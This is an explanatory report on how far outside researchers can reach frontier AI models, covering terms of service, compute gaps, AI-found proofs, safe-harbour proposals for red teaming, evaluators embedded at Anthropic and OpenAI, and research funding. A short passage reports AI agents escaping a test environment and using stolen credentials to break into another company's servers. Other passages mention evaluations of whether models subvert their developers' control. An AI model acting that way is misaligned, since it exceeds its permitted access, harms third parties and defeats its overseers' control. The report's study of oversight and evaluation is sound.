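Rules against building competitors are much older than Fable 5, and several leading developers have them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product or train competing models without the company's approval. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid people to use its models' output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and its business agreement has a similar rule with "permitted" exceptions that are defined separately. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the service to develop competing models.

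None of these clauses makes clear whether a free model from a university competes with a commercial one. OLMo is free and has no sales staff, but someone who downloads it might not buy a ChatGPT subscription. A company can leave the question open for years and then enforce its own reading. Anthropic, for example, can suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the rule. So a cautious group will probably use an open-weight model with a permissive licence to generate its training data. Fortune reported in July that more American businesses were also discussing open models.

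Vetted users can get access to a stronger model than the public gets. By September 2026, Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.1 beyond its first partners to approved users, through what its *System Card* (2026) calls trusted access programmes. The company has verification schemes for biology and security, so a university laboratory that studies viruses can apply. Its help pages describe no such scheme for people who train language models.

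Vetted access helps more on some tasks than others. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, a safeguard interrupted Fable in 21% of trials, and Fable scored 84.3% to Mythos's 88%. Vetting also gives the developer some influence over what researchers do. Researchers who must describe a project to get approval may propose a safer one, as grant applicants might.

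### Models that nobody outside can use

Companies withhold some models even from vetted users. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones internal. Anthropic said keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

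Even when a company does release a model, outsiders get it later than the company's staff. Lambert estimated that Fable's underlying model had been ready for more than two months before the public could use it. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours the tasks take skilled humans. It reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model two months newer can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long, and one six months newer about three times as long. The staff of a leading developer may have that advantage over everyone else throughout the year.

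An independent researcher has nothing to negotiate under this kind of restriction. There is no contract to read, no filter to complain about, and often no public description of the model.

### Cheaper models and more work per person

The models that people can buy have become much cheaper for the same quality. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. A $1,000 grant would have paid for about 3,300 questions at the first price and 2.5 million at the second.

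The models can also complete longer tasks without help. METR measures task length by how long the work would take a person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. That was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks with checkable answers. A two-person group can give such a model a job that would take a colleague three working days, with roughly even odds of success, and run several attempts at once.

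Some results from 2026 needed very few people. One researcher working with Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that experts had examined for two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Many university groups could raise that sum, but in July not all of them could have bought access to the model.

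In October the start-up Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills about 15,000 pages. The company's staff directed dozens of agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own), which did the work in 24 days. A few years earlier, a project of that size would have needed a large international collaboration and probably decades.

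Studies of ordinary programmers give a more modest picture. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) covers 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). People still had to decide what to build, test it and persuade somebody to use it. A small group has to do those jobs too, and in research, deciding what to build may be the hardest.

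Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate how much coding agents help researchers. If a researcher spends half their time on code, and every idea needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, instant coding can at most double their output. The gain can be larger if the researcher can replace some thinking with quick experiments. Kwa concludes from figures Anthropic published for the second quarter of 2026 that agents have more than doubled what its individual researchers achieve. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The result also may not apply to university groups, which have fewer chips for quick experiments than Anthropic's staff do.

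### Thousands of agents and faster research

Large developers use the same tools on a much larger scale. In 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a single mathematical problem, or about 880,000 agent-hours. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, the total would be about 160 billion tokens. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, an outsider would have paid about $8 million for the output alone. Ten agents running for the same time would have cost about $8,000.

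In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic says that its restricted model, Mythos 5, trained a model that beat one published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller, with only high-level guidance from people. Researchers with little hardware would benefit greatly from a tool like that, because they most need small models that work well, but in June hardly any of them could use it.

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up a leading developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team interviewed about 15 people and examined employee surveys, data on chips and staffing, and internal test results, including results for unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as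 fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the analysts treat the tests. It falls to 1.4 if they include other developers' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on vaguer ones may be slower. But METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

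Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", much like the reason it had given for limiting Fable. Outsiders may therefore learn that a leading developer has sped up without learning how.

The assessment also went further than the company's earlier statements. In June, Anthropic had seen no lasting doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, and in September it considered its newest model's effect in line with existing trends. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The two views differ little numerically. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace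 to 1.8 times its earlier level. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

Anthropic had called in June for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Critics like Howard could fairly point out that the company's own research was getting faster. Anthropic could reply, as one of its founders had earlier in the year, that holding back alone made little sense.

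### What a hundredth of the compute can do

Whether AI help closes the gap depends partly on how quickly extra computing stops paying off. Suppose that research output grows as compute raised to some power, a. A group with 1% of a rival's compute then produces this fraction of the rival's output:

relative output = 0.01ᵃ

If a is 1, the group produces 1% as much. The smaller a is, the less its lack of chips matters.

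| Group's compute compared with its rival's | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| 1% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.004% (64 H100s against OpenAI's 1.74 million) | 5% | 0.6% | 0.08% |

The last row overstates OpenAI's research advantage, because OpenAI uses many of its chips to serve customers. But the comparison treats the two sides' people, data and models as equally good, which favors the small group.

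No good direct measurement of a exists, and indirect estimates vary widely. Chen and colleagues' figures on language-processing papers suggest a low value. The fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had about 27 times as much computing capacity per paper as the rest and about 1.7 times as many citations. That fits an a of roughly 0.16, at which a group with 1% of another's compute would get almost half as many citations. But citations and hardware capacity are rough proxies for output and compute.

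Mathematics is at the other extreme. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Its unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). Someone with the same model and 1% of the computing could have tried 40 similar problems and expected results on three or four. Here a is close to 1, because each attempt is separate, so twice as many chips can make twice as many attempts.

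Many AI experiments fall between these cases. A team can test a hundred training methods in parallel, but has to see the results before it knows what to try next. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies to estimate whether more research labour can make up for fewer chips. One version of their model implied that it can, in which case cheap agents will help small groups a great deal. Another implied that it mostly can't, which would leave those groups with more ideas than they can test. Keller Jordan's small training contest may eventually provide better evidence, since anyone can enter it and every record is public. METR has already used it to study which improvements came from people and which from agents.

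If a is below 1, many small groups can also produce more in total than one large rival with the same number of chips. For example, if a is 0.5, a group with 1% of the rival's compute produces 10% as much, so a hundred such groups together produce ten times as much as the rival. Hanson's argument about large communities of inventors follows a similar logic. Their results add up this way only if the groups study different things and share what they find. A company can also divide its chips among a hundred teams, though it may be less willing to let all of them choose their own subjects.

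None of these fractions measures whether a small group can do more than it used to. Suppose a group produces 10 units of research a year and its rival produces 100, and then better models multiply both by ten. The group now produces 100 units, as much as its rival did before, but still a tenth of what the rival does now. If the rival also has a private model that doubles its pace, the group's output falls to a twentieth of the rival's, even though it has grown tenfold.

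The absolute gains are real and may be accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress across the field and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, apparently because of models trained to reason step by step. These gains are enough for a group that wants to find a flaw in a public model or analyse its own data, but the relative gap matters to one that wants to train a frontier model or publish before a company does.

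### Who proved it first

The risk of losing such a race became public in September 2026 with a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A $1 million Millennium Prize problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. On 8 September OpenAI, which had used 10,000 agents on the problem, published a computer-checked proof that it need not. The proof shows that speeds can become infinite, or "blow up", under a smooth outside force.

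The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool in the preceding two months, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports both accounts.

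The public evidence is inconclusive. Researchers who know the same literature often try the same method, and the timing fits either account. The two sides may also mean different things. Someone can hear that a method is promising without reading any of the work. That tip alone can be valuable to a company that can put 10,000 agents on it the same day, while a mathematician who gets a similar tip can change plans for the next year.

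The dispute gives outsiders a practical reason to be careful with unpublished ideas. OpenAI's European consumer terms let it use prompts to develop its services, and users have to opt out to stop it from training models on them. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it to train on customers' content, but The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable users had to let it store their prompts for up to 30 days. Nothing suggests that either company searches those records for theorems. But a researcher who wants to be certain that ideas stay private has to run a model on private hardware, and that model may be weaker.

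On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force. This is a stronger result, because zero force counts as a smooth force. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. According to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026), AI helped heavily with both proofs, and both have versions that a computer can check. So, ten weeks later, a very small team went further than 10,000 agents had. But one of the two main authors works for OpenAI's closest rival, so this is not a clear victory for independent research.

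### Checking and improving AI proofs

Mathematicians without access to the strongest models can still check the proofs those models produce. Many AI proofs now come in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Mathematicians don't have to trust the company that wrote the proof, but they do have to check that its definitions and final statement mean what they should. Checking a proof this way takes expertise and ordinary computers, and a developer can't prevent it once the proof is public.

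Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with Claude and released on the same day as the fluid results. It filled 17 million lines of Lean, more than any person could read. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, used his own computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

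About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October collection came with code that a computer could check (Xena Project, 2026). People had to read the other 400 or so, which is slower. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after release because of a sign error. Specialists who examine the rest will influence which results others accept, and they can stop at any time, but OpenAI set the subject of their work by choosing the 4,000 problems.

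Outsiders can also improve a model's result. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, including finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who published the result in October, simplified and strengthened the proof. Anyone can build on their paper, but only Anthropic can decide who uses the model.

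## Outside evaluators and critics, 2020 to 2026

People who test AI products for bias or danger usually need the company's permission to use the product, and the most revealing evidence is often in the company's files. Mathematicians, by contrast, can check a published proof without help from the company whose model wrote it.

Outside evaluators can still have influence with very little computing power. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A year later Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. Microsoft had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM had halved its rate to 17%. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered,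 misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that bad publicity prompted the improvements, though the companies may have differed in other ways.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell were leading a team on the ethics of AI at Google. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which they wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others, described risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from the web, and people's tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. In November managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if she got no answer she would arrange a date to leave. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says that she had not resigned and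 that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had given reviewers only a day. About 2,700 employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper came out the next month and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, partly because of the dispute.

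A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other charities. Its staff choose their own subjects, and no company can block their papers. But unlike Gebru's old team, they can't see how Google builds its models.

University researchers may also depend on the companies they study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. They examined 135 AI professors at four leading North American universities and could determine how 83 were funded. Of those, 48 (58%) had received a grant or fellowship from one of 14 technology companies. Of 33 professors who worked on AI ethics, 32 had at some point received such funding or worked for one of the companies.

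Hao and colleagues found that only 29% of papers with a known type of funder had company funding, but they counted funding for each paper, not over researchers' whole careers. Neither figure shows that anyone changed a finding. A company does not need to ask researchers to change their findings if it can support those whose questions already suit it.

### A safe harbour for testing

AI companies' terms commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but people testing a model for dangerous behaviour have to try to bypass them. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed protections for these testers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed a letter supporting the proposal.

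Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, such as giving the company time to fix a flaw. This would protect researchers against claims under computer-crime law, the law against breaking digital locks, and the companies' own terms. Companies would also stop closing these researchers' accounts, or at least offer a fair appeal. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet the researchers, so that a company could not reserve access for people it expected to be friendly.

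Outside critics have been both suspended and sued. Midjourney suspended the film artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the proposal, while he was showing that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, over how it had collected posts for critical reports. In March 2024, after eight months of litigation, a judge dismissed the case and found that X wanted to punish the group for what it had published.

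Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some protection to people who reported ordinary security flaws. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended this protection to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research, though the proposal described the scope as still unclear. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting schemes for other companies, published standard wording that its customers can adopt for AI research.

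These promises protect researchers better against lawsuits than against account closures. Companies have a reason to hesitate before promising to keep accounts open, because a request for help with a pathogen looks the same whether a biologist or a terrorist sends it. Vetting researchers would help, but someone has to pay for it. Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law on digital locks. The office refused in October 2024, partly because it thought the companies' control over their own services was the main obstacle to the research.

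### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A safe harbour would help people test products already on sale, but some dangers arise before then. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety laboratory Apollo Research, argues that nobody could have caught this by testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

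In September Dario Amodei promised such access at Anthropic and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work there. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

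In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the nonprofit's terms for a six-week pilot from early December. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which gives the terms of METR's new work at the company.

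| Evaluator and company | Who chooses the questions | What the evaluator can publish | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR has proposed its own programme: incidents, control of agents and research speed | Its risk assessments, without a veto | Some sensitive information |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one large training run that OpenAI selected | Its findings, possibly after a delay | Confidential information |
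| Apollo at OpenAI | Both agreed on four claims about whether models subvert their developers' control | Two reports | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Both agreed on a review of OpenAI's alignment tests | One report, with Transluce as editor | Non-public information, and every result on internal-only models |

These evaluators depend on the companies for access more than for money. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce and its staff take no payment either, but OpenAI covers their computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for anything extra. Transluce can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

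The most restrictive clause concerns unreleased models. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't tell the public anything about the results. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members can act on it if they choose. Apollo also faces limits on publishing evidence from staff. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

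Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

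The fourth organisation, Goodfire, is a start-up that studies what happens inside models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good on its own. Goodfire also has ties to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025.

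### What METR could and could not publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an evaluator with this kind of access can publicly disagree with the company that grants it. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR published its original review together with an updated one, which anticipated revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

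A later disagreement between METR and Anthropic was possible only because METR could compare the public and private versions of a document. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was accurate on that figure, but someone who read only the public version would not have known how close the company thought it was to its own warning threshold.

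The limits became clearer in November, when METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving and Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind it. METR used its right to disclose how far its findings rested on the missing material, and printed a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some deletions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Redaction need not be so heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR reported that, apart from cases noted in the text, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

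Readers therefore get only a conclusion and a reason to trust the people who reached it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so an auditor has little to verify, and other experts can't improve the methods without seeing the data. Anthropic answers that some of this information would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons can apply to the same document, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a deletion was justified.

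SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with banks, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR's published criticism is good evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a harsh report might end the access on which most of its influence depends.

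### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation. A week later, both sides gave their accounts in public, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

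Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also warned that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly.

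OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly what information they shared.

Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. OpenAI did not cut off METR, one of the four organisations it signed with in November. But whoever was right, an engineer who is not on the approved list and has noticed something an evaluator should know now has reason to hesitate before getting in touch, given what happened to three former colleagues.

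### Subpoenas, lost grants and a survey of critics

Critics who don't rely on AI companies for access can still face legal costs. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, the company sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for a small advocacy group called Encode, said a sheriff's deputy brought one to his home in the evening. OpenAI sought his private messages about a Californian AI bill, among other things. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said insurers then refused to cover his organisation.

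Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that such requests are normal in a lawsuit. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the critics and whether they were working with Musk. Encode said it had no money from Musk. OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for questions about Musk, but it doesn't obviously justify requests for messages about state legislation. Joshua Achiam, a senior researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

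American researchers have also lost public money, including the misinformation research grants that the National Science Foundation cancelled in 2025. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor speech. Most of them were from groups that study or campaign against harmful content online. One of the five, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, already lived in the United States and obtained a court order temporarily protecting him from arrest and deportation.

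The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* surveys the organisation's members, who do not take money from large technology companies. Of the AI researchers who answered, 72% named a lack of transparency from developers as a major barrier. Of all respondents, 55% said their personal safety was getting worse. The Coalition's announcement does not give the number of respondents, so these percentages may come from a small sample. The Coalition also campaigns for better access to company data and more funding, and researchers who have had trouble with companies or governments are more likely to join it. The survey is therefore useful for learning what these critics experience, but it can't show how common those experiences are among AI researchers in general.

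### Donors with shares in AI companies

The Coalition adds that people close to Silicon Valley increasingly control the remaining money, and that they would rather fund work on remote catastrophes than on biased decisions, profiling or lost jobs. It says other charities worry that the Trump administration will target them if they fund research on subjects such as disinformation. The complaint about who funds research has some basis, though the line between remote and present harms has become less clear since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers.

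The largest private funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports many smaller safety groups, led its first large funding round. Neither man first made his fortune from an AI company. Tallinn has described such investments as a way to encourage safety, and Moskovitz has moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit to reduce the conflict of interest.

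Relying on a few donors is risky even when they ask for nothing in return. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying, and safety researchers lost grants they had planned their work around.

METR shows that a group can avoid company money and still find support. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to fund large proposals. METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than ten times that amount in yearly pay.

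Safety groups may soon find it much harder to avoid money from AI companies. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and employees have promised shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has said it will match. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, they will be able to turn these pledges into cash more easily. Even if donors attach no conditions to their gifts, a group that argued for stopping Anthropic's training would be asking for something that could shrink its donors' fortunes.
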